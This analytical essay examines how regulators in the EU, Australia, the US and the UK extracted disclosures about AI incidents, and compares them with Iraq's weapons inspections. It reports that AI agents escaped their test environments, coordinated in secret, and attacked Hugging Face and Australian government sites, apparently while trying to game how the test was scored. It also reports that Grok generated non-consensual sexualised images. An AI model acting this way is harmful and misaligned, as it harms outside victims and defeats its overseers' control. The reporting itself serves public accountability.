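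Accounts differ on when the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. An article on Mondaq gives 29 August. Mätzler, whose firm represents model developers in such dealings, gives 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The earlier date is almost certainly right, because Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported on 26 August that the office had already sent them. The later date may come from a LinkedIn post by Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, published on the weekend of 29 August and quoted in AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026).

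One set of requests went to developers of the most advanced models and asked how they secured those models, used outside testers and monitored the models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies and concerned copyright and training data. The requests were a form of compelled disclosure. A developer that ignores one, or answers it incompletely, risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, according to Mondaq.

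The Commission did not name the recipients at first. According to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), Virkkunen said the requests had not gone to every developer, because her officials had already been in close contact with some. In October she confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients, along with several Chinese companies.

*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported that both companies had by then volunteered documents about the break-ins and that the AI Office had judged them insufficient. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (The Next Web, 2026) repeated this without verifying it. It is unclear whether Euronews meant the August requests or later ones. Virkkunen's descriptions in October match the August questions, which were more about general safety practice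 than particular incidents.

Lawyers questioned whether the AI Act applied, since the break-ins happened during testing, before the models were on the market. Barry Scannell of the law firm William Fry told Euronews that it was "a bit of a stretch" to treat an agent's escape from a test as putting it into service, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). A Commission official replied that the AI Office would not police testing, but that the law applies once a model escapes and affects the EU market. A company that doubted the office's authority could still have good reason to answer its information requests, because the office will judge its products for years.

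On 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions, this time about the incidents themselves. It asked how many there had been, which had occurred in Europe, which models were responsible and what the companies had changed afterwards. A few days later Virkkunen described the questions to Portuguese journalists in Lisbon, in an interview covered by DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*. She said that all the companies had answered the August requests and that her officials were still analysing the replies.

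Virkkunen also said that the companies had filed the incident reports EU law requires, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*. But the Commission still lacked complete information and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies themselves sometimes did not seem to know what their agents were doing. She did not accuse either company of filing a false report, but she could not tell how many reports were missing.

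In her October interview, she gave companies one reason to be careful about what they disclosed voluntarily. Asked about industry warnings that AI might wipe out humanity, she said that these could be marketing, but that a company that calls its system very dangerous should not put it on the market. US officials had used Anthropic's warnings against it in a similar way in June.

### The Australian inquiry

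Australia's parliament had set up a committee on AI in August, before anyone in government knew of the Medicare breach. The committee called OpenAI to a public hearing in Sydney on 6 October. Altman declined to appear and sent Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, who opened with an apology.

Kwon gave two reasons for the delay. He testified that OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting those affected, as quoted in ACS's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He also said that staff had thought of the breach as a technical matter and wanted to reach their technical counterparts, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. The first reason would explain the delay and the second would explain the choice of inbox, but neither explains why nobody told the government when Altman met Marles. Altman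 may not have known about the breach then.

Kwon also agreed with a suggestion that the breach "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email. By then, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. It was checking its agents' tests back to November 2025, and said it was spending more than $500,000 a day to review about 50 petabytes of data. Kwon said the company would now notify victims before it fully understood an incident, and it had reported a new breach in New South Wales within 48 hours.

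Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told the same hearing that the company had searched "hundreds of millions of transcripts" and found no similar breach of Australian government websites. The committee could not verify this during the hearing.

In a letter to Prime Minister Anthony Albanese on 12 October, the committee recommended that the government place independent experts inside leading AI companies to report on safety and incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). On 10 November Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations of a separate government review and promised a new AI safety regulator. The agent had broken no existing law, and OpenAI was not expected to face a penalty. Federal police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

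The proposals, none of which is yet law, do address the fear that admitting to an incident will bring punishment. The government expects to give companies that report incidents promptly some protection from penalties. The committee's final report, published in late November, goes further and would stop regulators from basing a penalty on information that companies must give to certain authorities, although regulators could still investigate independently, according to Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026). In Pauly's terms, this would be an assurance with the force of law, which a company can rely on more safely than an official's word. Investigators could still learn from a disclosure where to look.

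### The US inquiries

In September, Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach*. At the end of that month, an official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, confirmed to Reuters that the FTC was investigating several AI companies.

On 14 October the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, which are similar to subpoenas, for documents on safety incidents, according to an Axios report relayed by Bot Mutiny and based on one person familiar with the investigation. The break-ins gave the agency specific events to ask about, but they did not prompt the investigation if Axios is right that it began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack.

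Companies generally answer both these demands and the AI Office's questions in confidence. Regulators may therefore know much more about these incidents than the public does, and outsiders cannot compare what a company told EU officials with what it told US officials.

### When silence counts against a company

Economists have studied when firms will disclose bad news voluntarily. Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) showed that, under some conditions, firms cannot hide bad news by staying silent.

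Suppose, for illustration, that every AI developer has a safety record scored from 0 to 100, with all scores equally likely. A developer can publish its record or stay silent, but it can't publish a false one because outsiders would check. If outsiders assumed that silent developers scored 50, the average, every developer above 50 would publish to avoid being underrated. Only developers below 50 would still be silent, so outsiders would lower their estimate to 25. Developers between 25 and 50 would then publish too, and the process would repeat until only a developer with a score of zero had nothing to gain from publishing.

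This result assumes that outsiders can check what a firm publishes, that disclosure is free, and that outsiders know the firm has the facts. Ronald Dye's *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) drops the last assumption. In its model, a firm may not know the facts and cannot prove that it doesn't. Outsiders then cannot tell a silent firm with bad news from one with no news.

Let p be the chance that a developer knows its own record. Those that know it publish if their score is above some cut-off t and stay silent if it is below. At the cut-off, publishing and silence must be equally attractive, so t equals the average score of all silent developers, both the ignorant ones (who average 50) and the ones with something to hide (who average t/2):

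t = [(1 − p) × 50 + p × (t/100) × (t/2)] ÷ [(1 − p) + p × (t/100)]

This solves to t = 100 × √(1 − p) ÷ (1 + √(1 − p)).

| Chance that the developer knows its record (p) | Developers that know stay silent below a score of |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 41 |
| 0.9 | 24 |
| 0.99 | 9 |
| 1 | 0 |

Even a 10 per cent chance of honest ignorance lets roughly the worst quarter of the developers that do know keep quiet.

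Virkkunen's remark that companies sometimes do not know what their agents are doing is close to Dye's assumption, and the Medicare breach supports her remark. OpenAI said nothing from 18 June until August because it did not know about the breach. After learning of it in August, the company still said nothing until 10 September. The Australian government would have seen the same silence in both periods.

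The difference between OpenAI's two disclosures also fits the theory. After Hugging Face announced the attack, outsiders were looking for the culprit and might have traced it to OpenAI, so silence was risky. Nobody was asking about Medicare, so nobody could hold OpenAI's silence against it. Two cases are weak evidence, though, and the attack on Hugging Face was also much larger, which alone might have made OpenAI disclose it sooner.

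Neither model accounts for a firm that can choose how much it knows. If ignorance is an excuse, a developer has a reason not to search its logs, because it may find something that it must then either reveal or conceal. OpenAI's expensive review suggests that it did not avoid looking, at least after July. Now that OpenAI has announced the review, it will find it harder to claim ignorance, and outsiders can infer more from any future silence. Anthropic put itself in a similar position when it told the Australian committee that it had looked.

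Governments can also make it harder for developers to plead ignorance. One option Australia is considering would make it an offence to fail to prevent an AI model from causing harm. Home Affairs Minister Tony Burke said that nobody should be able to argue that they "did not know the computer was loaded". Such a law would give developers a reason to monitor their agents. But without protection for developers that report what they find, it would also make reporting riskier.

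Disclosure also carries legal risk. A nonprofit has sued OpenAI in California under the state's computer crime law over the Hugging Face breach, and the nonprofit's lawyers can use what OpenAI has published about the attack. OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit.

### How the companies described what happened

OpenAI used outside investigators to support its account of the Hugging Face attack. On 26 August it published its technical report on the same day as separate reports by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group. METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. It concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to work out how the test was scored.

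A company trying to minimise the episode would probably not have publicised those figures, and METR's involvement made them more believable than OpenAI's word alone. It also gave outsiders some of the checking that Grossman's and Milgrom's argument requires. But METR called its investigation brief, and outsiders could not learn from reports on one attack how many other incidents were in OpenAI's logs, where OpenAI was finding the Medicare breach that same month.

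OpenAI apologised in Australia. Kwon conceded that the breach should not have happened and that the company had reported it too late. He also called the breach accidental and "not super-sophisticated", and suggested that Australian organisations invest more in protecting their websites. The disclosure was face-saving, because his account lets OpenAI admit to poor judgment without admitting to concealment. The account may still be true, since the email to a public inbox is consistent with engineers treating the breach as routine, and a company intent on concealment would not have sent it.

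Anthropic attributed its break-ins to the way the tests were set up. The tests were supposed to keep the models away from "real-world" systems, AFP reports, but failed to do so. Misconfiguration explains how the models could reach outside organisations, but not why they attacked them. It is also a more comfortable explanation for a developer, because a test is easier to correct than a model's behaviour. Anthropic spoke before any outsider is known to have exposed the breaches, so unlike OpenAI in Sydney, it did not have to explain a long silence.

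### Anthropic's encryption papers

On 30 November Anthropic disclosed that unreleased Claude models had found a new theoretical attack on lattice-based encryption, which is designed to resist even quantum computers. No government is publicly known to have ordered the disclosure. The attack beats existing methods only when keys are far larger than anyone uses, according to a company statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Says It Found A Theoretical Way To Crack Encryption* (2026). Carrying it out would take a quantum computer with more atoms than the observable universe contains, according to NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026).

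There was informal pressure from rumours that an AI company had broken RSA-2048, an encryption method that banks rely on. Elon Musk wrote that he had "heard this from a few people". Researchers in the field had learned of the finding after a workshop at MIT in mid-November. Reuters' *Anthropic plans announcement around ‘the security of post-quantum encryption’, sources say* (2026) traces part of the speculation to a new group of cryptographers that an Anthropic engineer had announced on X the day before.

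This is much closer than the break-ins to the situation Grossman and Milgrom described. Outsiders believed that Anthropic had a result and assumed the worst, but the truth was much milder, so the company gained by publishing. Other mathematicians could also check its proofs, whereas nobody can check a company's statement that it has searched its logs. But the rumours probably affected when Anthropic published more than whether it did. It had already shared drafts with outside cryptographers and the US government, and the cryptographers were already preparing a statement.

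The AI companies may have found more than they published. On 2 December the National Security Agency said that leading AI companies had disclosed "recent discoveries" affecting the security of some encryption already in use, according to PBS News' *Tech companies back U.S. call to upgrade encryption systems* (2026). Two days earlier, Anthropic had said that its published results had no practical consequences for today's systems. Both statements can be true if the agency meant other findings, but NDTV Profit's *Anthropic, Apple Join Call For Encryption Overhaul On AI Threat* (2026) described the connection as unclear. The Financial Times' *OpenAI and Anthropic disclosures triggered US encryption warning* (2026) attributed the warning to disclosures by both companies.

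Matthew Prince, who runs the internet security company Cloudflare, said he had been briefed on "something" and could not yet give all the details. There is a good reason to tell the government about an encryption flaw before telling the public, because a published flaw helps attackers until people replace the systems that contain it.

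## Grok's image editing under threat of bans and fines, 2026

Elon Musk's company xAI makes the chatbot Grok, which runs both as a separate app and inside his social network, X. In late December 2025, X users began asking Grok to alter photos of real people so that they appeared undressed or nearly so, and the edited images appeared publicly. Two weeks into January 2026, X said it had blocked this. This claim by Musk's two companies was much easier for outsiders to check than what OpenAI and Anthropic said about their agents' break-ins, little of which outsiders could check because those companies held the logs.

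AI Forensics, a research group, studied 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January, and found people in "minimal attire" in 53 per cent of the images, according to Computer Weekly. About four-fifths of those people appeared to be women. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites a count by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, of at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. Much of what Grok produced was on X's own site, so X could learn what Grok was doing without searching its records.

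### From blaming users to blocking edits

The first response came from Grok's own account, which posted that "we've identified lapses in safeguards and are urgently fixing them", as Fatimah (2026) reported on 3 January in *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images*. Grok generates its own posts, so this was weak evidence that anyone at xAI was working on a fix. X's official safety account put the responsibility on users and warned of consequences for anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). Musk repeatedly mocked the complaints, The Record reported.

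Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, contacted X on 5 January and gave it until 9 January to explain how it was protecting British users. X replied in time, according to *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes* (Mann, 2026). That week the European Commission ordered X to keep all its internal documents about Grok until the end of 2026, as The Decoder's *UK regulator investigates X over Grok AI's role in generating sexualized deepfakes* reports. Malaysia's communications regulator, the MCMC, also asked for an explanation. It complained that X's replies of 7 and 9 January relied mainly on users reporting abuse and did not address risks in the tool's design, according to Bernama, the national news agency.

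By Friday 9 January, X had limited Grok's image tools on its network to paying subscribers. Bloomberg Government's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) reported that the separate Grok app still let people make images for free. Fortune (2026) reported the same day that three US senators had urged Apple and Google to remove both X and Grok from their app stores. The senators could not order the removal, but it would have cut both products off from new phone users everywhere.

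The paywall angered governments further. Michigan Public (2026) reported that the British technology secretary, Liz Kendall, called it "insulting" that people could still use the service if they paid. X told a trade magazine that it had limited photo editing to paying users and that even those users could not edit people into revealing clothing, according to Campaign Asia's *X removes Grok undressing feature following backlash*. But X announced the same block for subscribers a few days later, which casts doubt on its claim that the block was already in place.

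According to Fortune (2026), Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January and Malaysia followed the next day, making them the first two countries to do so. Ofcom opened a formal investigation into X on 12 January. It can fine a company up to £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and in the worst cases ask a court to have a site blocked in the UK. Bernama (2026) reported that Malaysia's communications minister said on 13 January that he had asked officials to consider legal action, though he had restricted only Grok, not X as a whole.

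According to DW, X announced on 14 January that it had taken technical measures to stop the Grok account, which people tag in public posts, from editing images of real people to show them in revealing clothing. This applied to all users, including subscribers. X also said it would block users from generating such images in places where they are illegal. Gizmodo pointed out that X had set different rules for people who opened the Grok tab instead of tagging the account, while Campaign Asia reported that the location-based blocks would cover all Grok products. X therefore promised much less for the Grok tab and the separate app than for public posts in countries with no law against the images. Both restrictions blocked access but left the model able to make the images.

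### What the timing can show

The order of events rules out some causes for each step.

| What X did | Pressure already in place | Pressure that came later |
|---|---|---|
| Early January: told users that they were responsible | Public complaints | Blocks in Indonesia and Malaysia; Ofcom's investigation |
| By 9 January: limited image tools on X to subscribers | Questions from Ofcom and Malaysia; the Commission's order to keep documents | Blocks in Indonesia and Malaysia; Ofcom's investigation |
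| 14 January: blocked edits through the Grok account and added blocks by place | Blocks in Indonesia and Malaysia; Ofcom's investigation | A ban in the Philippines; an order to stop from California's attorney general; the Commission's investigation |

X imposed the paywall by the day of Ofcom's deadline, which suggests that it wanted something to show regulators. But other governments were also pressing X, and a paywall brings in money. The national blocks came later, so they cannot have caused the paywall.

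The case that outside pressure changed X's behaviour is stronger for 14 January, when X announced a technical block after resisting one for about two weeks. The announcement came within four days of the first national ban, but so many demands arrived in those four days that it is impossible to tell from the dates which ones mattered. The announcement date is also an imperfect guide to when X gave way, because X was already changing the tool by 13 January, when The Telegraph noticed Grok rejecting requests.

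The scope of the restrictions is better evidence of why X acted than their dates. X geoblocked the images where they were illegal, and Campaign Asia reported that the UK would be included if a planned law went ahead. X therefore seems to have been responding more to legal risk than to the harm, which did not stop at borders. Even if X was simply following local law, as it could argue, legislatures would still have decided how far the blocks reached.

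Ofcom said in October that xAI had restricted the separate Grok service in January "following engagement with Ofcom", so that people could not generate or view images of real people in revealing clothes. Ofcom has an interest in taking credit for the change. It had no power to investigate images made in the separate app, which falls into a gap in the Online Safety Act. If its engagement did lead to the restriction, xAI gave way to a regulator that could not punish it for those images, although Ofcom could fine X.

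### What reporters found when they tried it again

The block did not work everywhere at once. On the evening of 14 January, reporters could still make revealing images of a person with a free account in the Grok app, according to Techyes' *X grok ai policy update deepfake bikini poses*, a copy of a news report. The next day, The Washington Times (2026) wrote that several other reports had also found the feature still working.

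Reuters ran the most systematic test, described in The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don't consent*. Nine reporters in the US and the UK uploaded fully clothed photos of themselves and one another and asked Grok to sexualise or humiliate the person shown, making clear that the person had not consented. Between 14 and 16 January, Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 prompts, or 82 per cent. On 27 and 28 January, it did so for 29 of 43, or 67 per cent. Across both rounds, only seven replies described a request as inappropriate. The other unsuccessful prompts got no answer, a generic error or an image of somebody else.

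Reuters had asked the companies for comment five days before the second round, so they could have tightened the tool in between. Reuters could not tell whether they had. The gap between the two rounds, 82 and 67 per cent, may be due to chance. If Grok's true rate had stayed the same, a gap at least that large would still appear at least one time in ten. Neither figure is an estimate of how often ordinary users succeeded, since the reporters chose their own prompts.

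Reuters also gave the same or nearly the same prompts to ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama, and none of them produced an image. This is the most damaging result for xAI, because it shows that three rivals were already refusing such requests. In June, Anthropic could answer that nobody knows how to build safeguards that resist every jailbreak, but that defense doesn't cover the Reuters prompts, which were plain requests that mentioned the lack of consent.

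X's announcement may still have been true. The reporters found that Grok's public account had stopped producing the earlier flood of images, which was X's clearest promise. X had promised to block other images only where they were illegal, and much of what the reporters obtained may have been legal, since they did not ask for nudity or explicit sex acts. In the US, at least, the test mainly showed how little X had promised. The British results are harder to explain, because Ofcom said xAI restricted the separate app in January. That restriction may have come after the tests or worked badly. xAI answered Reuters with a stock line, "Legacy Media Lies", and did not say what it had changed.

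### Why this was easy to check

To test Grok, a reporter needed only an account and a photo of a willing colleague, and could see at a glance whether the block had failed. The reporter could also repeat the request dozens of times at almost no expense and publish the success rate without giving anyone dangerous instructions. A claim about hacking ability is harder to test because it takes skilled testers, suitable target systems and some argument about whether the result was new, as the dispute over Amazon's report on Fable 5 showed. A full test of a biological weapons capability would require making something too dangerous to make.

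Ofcom used a similar method. On 17 February it announced a "behavioural audit" of X and Grok, in which its researchers would use the service through Ofcom's accounts and devices during February and March, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026). Ofcom could compare the results with what X told it. The Australian committee could not check Anthropic's statement about its transcripts in this way.

Even in this case, researchers and journalists could not check everything. Researchers could count images in public posts but not those that people made privately in the app. A geographic block has to be tested from the place it covers, so sending prompts from London does little to test a block in Kuala Lumpur. Journalists could not lawfully try to generate images of child abuse, the worst of the alleged outputs.

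### Restored access and open cases

Malaysia had said it would keep its block until X put effective safeguards in place. It restored access on 23 January, two days after officials met X's representatives to obtain commitments. Bernama's *MCMC Lifts Temporary Access Restriction On Grok* (2026) quotes the regulator as saying that X "has confirmed" the required measures. The Daily Tribune (2026) noted that the regulator did not say what the measures were or whether it had tested them. The regulator had also appointed lawyers to start legal proceedings.

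The Philippines announced its ban on 15 January, after X's statement, according to RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore. The Philippines later lifted its ban too.

Regulators investigating past conduct could not end their cases so simply. When X announced its measures, Ofcom (2026) called them "a welcome development" but continued its investigation to find out what had gone wrong. It discovered that accounts whose age X had not verified could still view some pornography, a fault unrelated to the Grok reports. X fixed the fault, and on 14 October Ofcom set aside that part of the case without making a finding, narrowing the case to illegal content and the handling of complaints. This is the clearest example in the affair of a regulator easing its pressure after a company corrected a specific problem the regulator had raised.

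By then SpaceXAI, as xAI is now called, had also stopped users with British internet addresses from making, viewing or sharing pornographic images through the separate Grok service, and had stopped its companion chatbots from having sexually explicit conversations with them. Ofcom again credited its own engagement with the company for the changes.

Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026) still listed the main British case as open in early December. Nearly eleven months after the investigation began, Ofcom had not issued the provisional notice that must come before a fine. The UK's data protection regulator has also opened an investigation, according to the law firm CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes*.

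The European Commission opened its own investigation on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (European Commission, 2026) says the investigation will examine whether X assessed the risks of Grok before adding it to the network, and whether X sent the Commission the report that the law requires. This part of the case is about disclosure, because large platforms must declare the risks their services pose. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual reports mentioned Grok. One report rated the spread of child abuse material a "low risk item". X may argue that Grok is a separate service, but Vergnolle argues that it is either part of X or related closely enough that the reports should have covered it. The Commission had not decided the case by 3 December, and Vergnolle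 writes that the US administration is putting intense pressure on it to enforce the law less.

In the US, California's attorney general ordered the companies in a letter on 16 January to stop generating non-consensual explicit images. By the time Reuters published its tests, 35 state attorneys general had written to xAI asking how it would prevent such images, and California described its investigation as "still very much underway". Private plaintiffs have also sued, and Vergnolle cites a complaint that accuses xAI of leaving out "industry-standard guardrails".

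In December, an EU ban took effect on AI systems that make sexually explicit images of identifiable people without their consent. Axadle's *EU Ban on Sexualized AI Deepfakes Takes Effect* traces the ban to the outrage over Grok. The Commission also sent formal questions to Apple's and Google's app stores, Google Search and Meta about how they protect users from such tools. These questions can lead to an investigation and a fine, unlike the three senators' request that Apple and Google act eleven months earlier.

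## Iraq, 1991–2003: weapons destroyed but never proved gone

Iraq's claim that it had no chemical or biological weapons left was harder to check than X's claims about Grok, which a reporter could test with an account and a photograph. UN inspectors worked in Iraq for more than seven years in the 1990s, and for almost four months in 2002 and 2003, without settling whether it still had such weapons. They had supervised the destruction of large quantities that Iraq declared. In the summer of 1991, Iraq secretly destroyed most of what it had not declared, and it could not prove this afterwards. The United States led an invasion in March 2003 to remove weapons that no longer existed.

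### The terms of Resolution 687

*United Nations Security Council Resolution 687* (1991) gave Iraq fifteen days to declare its chemical and biological weapons, its ballistic missiles with a range above 150 kilometres and its nuclear-weapons material. The declaration had to list locations, amounts and types, and include laboratories and factories. Iraq then had to let others destroy or remove all of it "under international supervision". A new UN Special Commission, UNSCOM, would inspect the chemical, biological and missile sites, and the IAEA would inspect the nuclear ones.

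The demand was backed by a severe threat. The ceasefire depended on Iraq's compliance, and Iraq, which was under sanctions, had imported 70 per cent of its food, medicine and agricultural chemicals before the war.

The Council set two tests for ending the sanctions. The ban on buying Iraqi goods, chiefly oil, would lapse once the Council had approved a compensation scheme for war damage and agreed that Iraq had finished disarming. The Council promised only to review the ban on selling goods to Iraq every sixty days, in light of the Iraqi government's "policies and practices" and its record on all relevant resolutions. Iraq could therefore disarm completely, regain the right to sell oil and still face limits on what it could buy. The first test was clearer, but any of the five permanent members could veto a decision that Iraq had met it.

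### Secret destruction in 1991

Iraq declared chemical weapons and missiles but denied having biological or nuclear weapons programmes, as recounted in *Unresolved Disarmament Issues* (2003) by UNMOVIC, the inspection body that replaced UNSCOM. Both denials were false. A plant called Al Hakam had produced more than 27,000 litres of biological warfare agent, and after invading Kuwait in August 1990 Iraq had started a crash programme to build a nuclear bomb within six months.

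Saddam Hussein recorded many meetings with his advisers, and US forces captured the recordings in 2003. Pauly draws on them in *Sanctions with Inspectors*, the Iraq chapter of his book. Saddam's son-in-law Hussein Kamel, the head of military industry, persuaded Saddam to declare only what the UN already knew. In the spring of 1991 Kamel told Jafar D. Jafar, the scientist preparing the nuclear disclosure, to leave out everything else. Tariq Aziz, the deputy prime minister, feared that admitting to banned weapons would give the United States a pretext to attack.

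That left Iraq with weapons it had denied having. Iraq later said that in early July 1991 Kamel ordered officials to destroy them, along with some of what it had declared. They destroyed filled bombs and warheads, bulk chemical and biological agents, missiles and launchers. Iraq told inspectors that it had wanted to get rid of items that would "complicate matters and prolong the process". The CIA reviewed the episode after the invasion and thought that Iraq had been trying to make its false declarations true "in a legalistic sense".

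Iraq's secrecy violated the resolution, which required supervised destruction. It also meant UNSCOM could not work out how much agent, precursor chemical and missile fuel Iraq had destroyed, or when, because Iraq said it had destroyed most of the documents too.

Some surviving records could help prove that Iraq had destroyed its weapons, but they could also expose earlier lies. The CIA found that Iraq had hidden documents showing what happened to the propellant for its Scud missiles. The documents would have helped show that Iraq was not hoarding fuel, but they would also have revealed that it had made its own oxidiser before 1991. At Rashdiya, the site of Iraq's centrifuge laboratory, the scientist Mahdi Obeidi had the building stripped to its frame, the topsoil removed and an exact replica put up with no detectable trace of enriched uranium. Obeidi at first assumed that Saddam meant to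 revive the programme later, but by 1993 he had concluded that the deceptions were mostly a reaction to foreign pressure.

Jafar later said, "One cover-up led to another, and another." *Harrer on Iraqi WMD* (Milan, 2020) quotes the remark from Gudrun Harrer's history of the nuclear inspections.

### Hussein Kamel's defection

By early 1995 UNSCOM had overwhelming evidence of a biological weapons programme. At a meeting that May, Aziz advised Saddam to admit it, because France and Russia wanted to ease the sanctions and could not defend such a large gap in Iraq's account. Kamel agreed to some admissions but argued against revealing that Iraq had loaded biological agents into weapons. On 1 July Iraq admitted producing the agents on a large scale but denied ever making weapons with them.

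On 7 August Kamel fled to Jordan, where he talked to UN inspectors and US intelligence officers. Nobody in Baghdad was sure what he would say. A senior official listed the programmes Kamel knew about, noting which ones Iraq had declared, and Iraq then admitted to all of them. Obeidi recalls that officials packed documents, microfiches and photographs into boxes, drove them to Kamel's chicken farm and locked them in a henhouse. On 18 August a security officer hinted to the inspectors that they should look there.

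In August 1995, after the weapons chief Hussein Kamel defected, Iraq led UN inspectors to weapons documents at his chicken farm and blamed him for the whole concealment. This let Iraq disclose the documents while saving face. The CIA later judged that the disclosure was also a "genuine attempt to come clean", and that large-scale concealment ended that year.

The disclosure did Iraq little good. Inspectors learned of previously unsuspected aerial bombs, missile warheads and spray tanks for biological weapons. Western governments took this as proof that Iraq deceived well and told the truth only when caught. They were largely right about this behavior, but they also concluded that Iraq must have more to hide. In November, Aziz told Saddam that the UN now knew of 200 bombs and that Iraq would have to prove it had destroyed them.

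### The inspectors leave

UNSCOM next investigated how Iraq had hidden things for so long, so it asked to enter military sites and Saddam's palaces. Iraqi leaders concluded that the weapons were a pretext for overthrowing them. Saddam told his advisers that Iraq would face sanctions with or without inspectors.

On 5 August 1998 Iraq stopped cooperating with the inspectors. It relented in November under threat of attack, then reversed its decision, and the inspectors left on 16 December, just before four days of American and British air strikes. At a meeting shortly before, Saddam worried that his colleagues might think he was holding something back, and told them, "We have nothing; not even one screw."

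UNSCOM had supervised the destruction of large quantities of weapons and taken apart the main facilities, but, as the Arms Control Association notes, it had much more trouble than the IAEA in accounting for past work. The IAEA (2003) reported that it had no unresolved questions about nuclear disarmament by December 1998. The technology probably explains part of the difference. A uranium enrichment plant is large and hard to explain away, whereas Iraq had passed off Al Hakam as a civilian plant from 1991 to 1995.

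### Resolution 1441 and the last inspections

In November 2002, as US forces gathered in the region, the Security Council passed Resolution 1441, reprinted in the Congressional Research Service's *Iraq-Kuwait*. The Council offered Iraq a "final opportunity" to disarm and demanded a complete declaration within 30 days. It warned that false statements or omissions, together with a failure to cooperate, would put Iraq in further "material breach" of its obligations. Inspectors returned on 27 November, and Iraq filed its declaration on 7 December.

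Iraq maintained that it had done nothing forbidden since the inspectors left in 1998. Hans Blix, who led UNMOVIC, told the Security Council in March 2003 that Iraq's declaration had disappointed him because it brought no new documentary evidence, according to the text of his briefing. He said Iraq had a highly developed administrative system and should have been able to find more.

The day before, UNMOVIC had finished its list of unresolved issues. Its staff had identified about 100 and grouped them into 29 clusters covering missiles, munitions, and chemical and biological agents. For each cluster, they suggested what Iraq could do to resolve it. The suggestions were meant to protect Iraq from demands for new evidence after it had supplied what the inspectors first asked for. But the staff conceded that it was easier to describe a gap than to list every way of closing it, a weakness Schelling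 had described in compellent demands.

Some gaps in Iraq's disclosures did look suspicious. Iraq named fewer than 132 experts and technicians from its entire chemical weapons programme, while UNMOVIC's databases listed more than 325 people with research or senior production roles at a single site. Inspectors also found an undeclared drone, and they found that the Al Samoud 2 missile had flown 183 kilometres in tests, 33 more than the limit, so Iraq began destroying those missiles on 1 March.

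UNMOVIC's inspectors found no forbidden chemical or biological activity from the years without inspections. UNMOVIC explained that, for this period, they had no declared stocks or factories to start from and had to verify an absence. It wrote that the "onus is clearly on Iraq" to provide the information that would give inspectors confidence.

The United States and its allies invaded two weeks later. Charles Duelfer, a former deputy head of UNSCOM, led the last stage of the American search for the weapons. *Regime Strategic Intent*, a chapter of his team's 2004 report, concluded that Iraq's capability had been "essentially destroyed in 1991", but that Saddam wanted to rebuild it after sanctions ended and the economy recovered, with a focus on missiles and battlefield chemical weapons. The declaration of December 2002 was therefore much closer to the truth than its critics believed, though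 there was reason to distrust Saddam's long-term intentions.

### Why clean inspections reassured so few people

An inspection that finds nothing is evidence of absence only to the extent that it would have found something. Suppose, for illustration, that an outsider starts out 70 per cent sure that Iraq has weapons, and that an inspection finds existing weapons with probability d. After n clean inspections, Bayes' rule puts the outsider's belief at

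0.7 × (1 − d)ⁿ ÷ [0.7 × (1 − d)ⁿ + 0.3].

If an observer is initially 70 per cent confident that Iraq still has weapons, and inspections find existing weapons half the time, one inspection that finds nothing lowers that confidence to 54 per cent and three lower it to 23 per cent. If inspections find existing weapons only a tenth of the time, three that find nothing lower it only to 63 per cent.

| Chance that an inspection finds existing weapons | After 1 clean inspection | After 3 | After 10 |
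|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 54% | 23% | under 1% |
| 10% | 68% | 63% | 45% |
| Either 50% or zero, each equally likely | 64% | 57% | 54% |

In the bottom row, the outsider suspects that Iraq may have hidden its weapons where inspectors can never find them. Further inspections soon stop reducing the outsider's belief that Iraq still has weapons, which never drops below about 54 per cent. Several governments had told UNMOVIC of germ factories mounted on trucks, usually in sets of three. The inspectors noted that such trucks might have left the roads before inspections began and that Iraq could easily dismantle them. They said much the same about underground plants. The factories on trucks did not exist, but a search that found nothing gave the inspectors almost no evidence about weapons of this kind.

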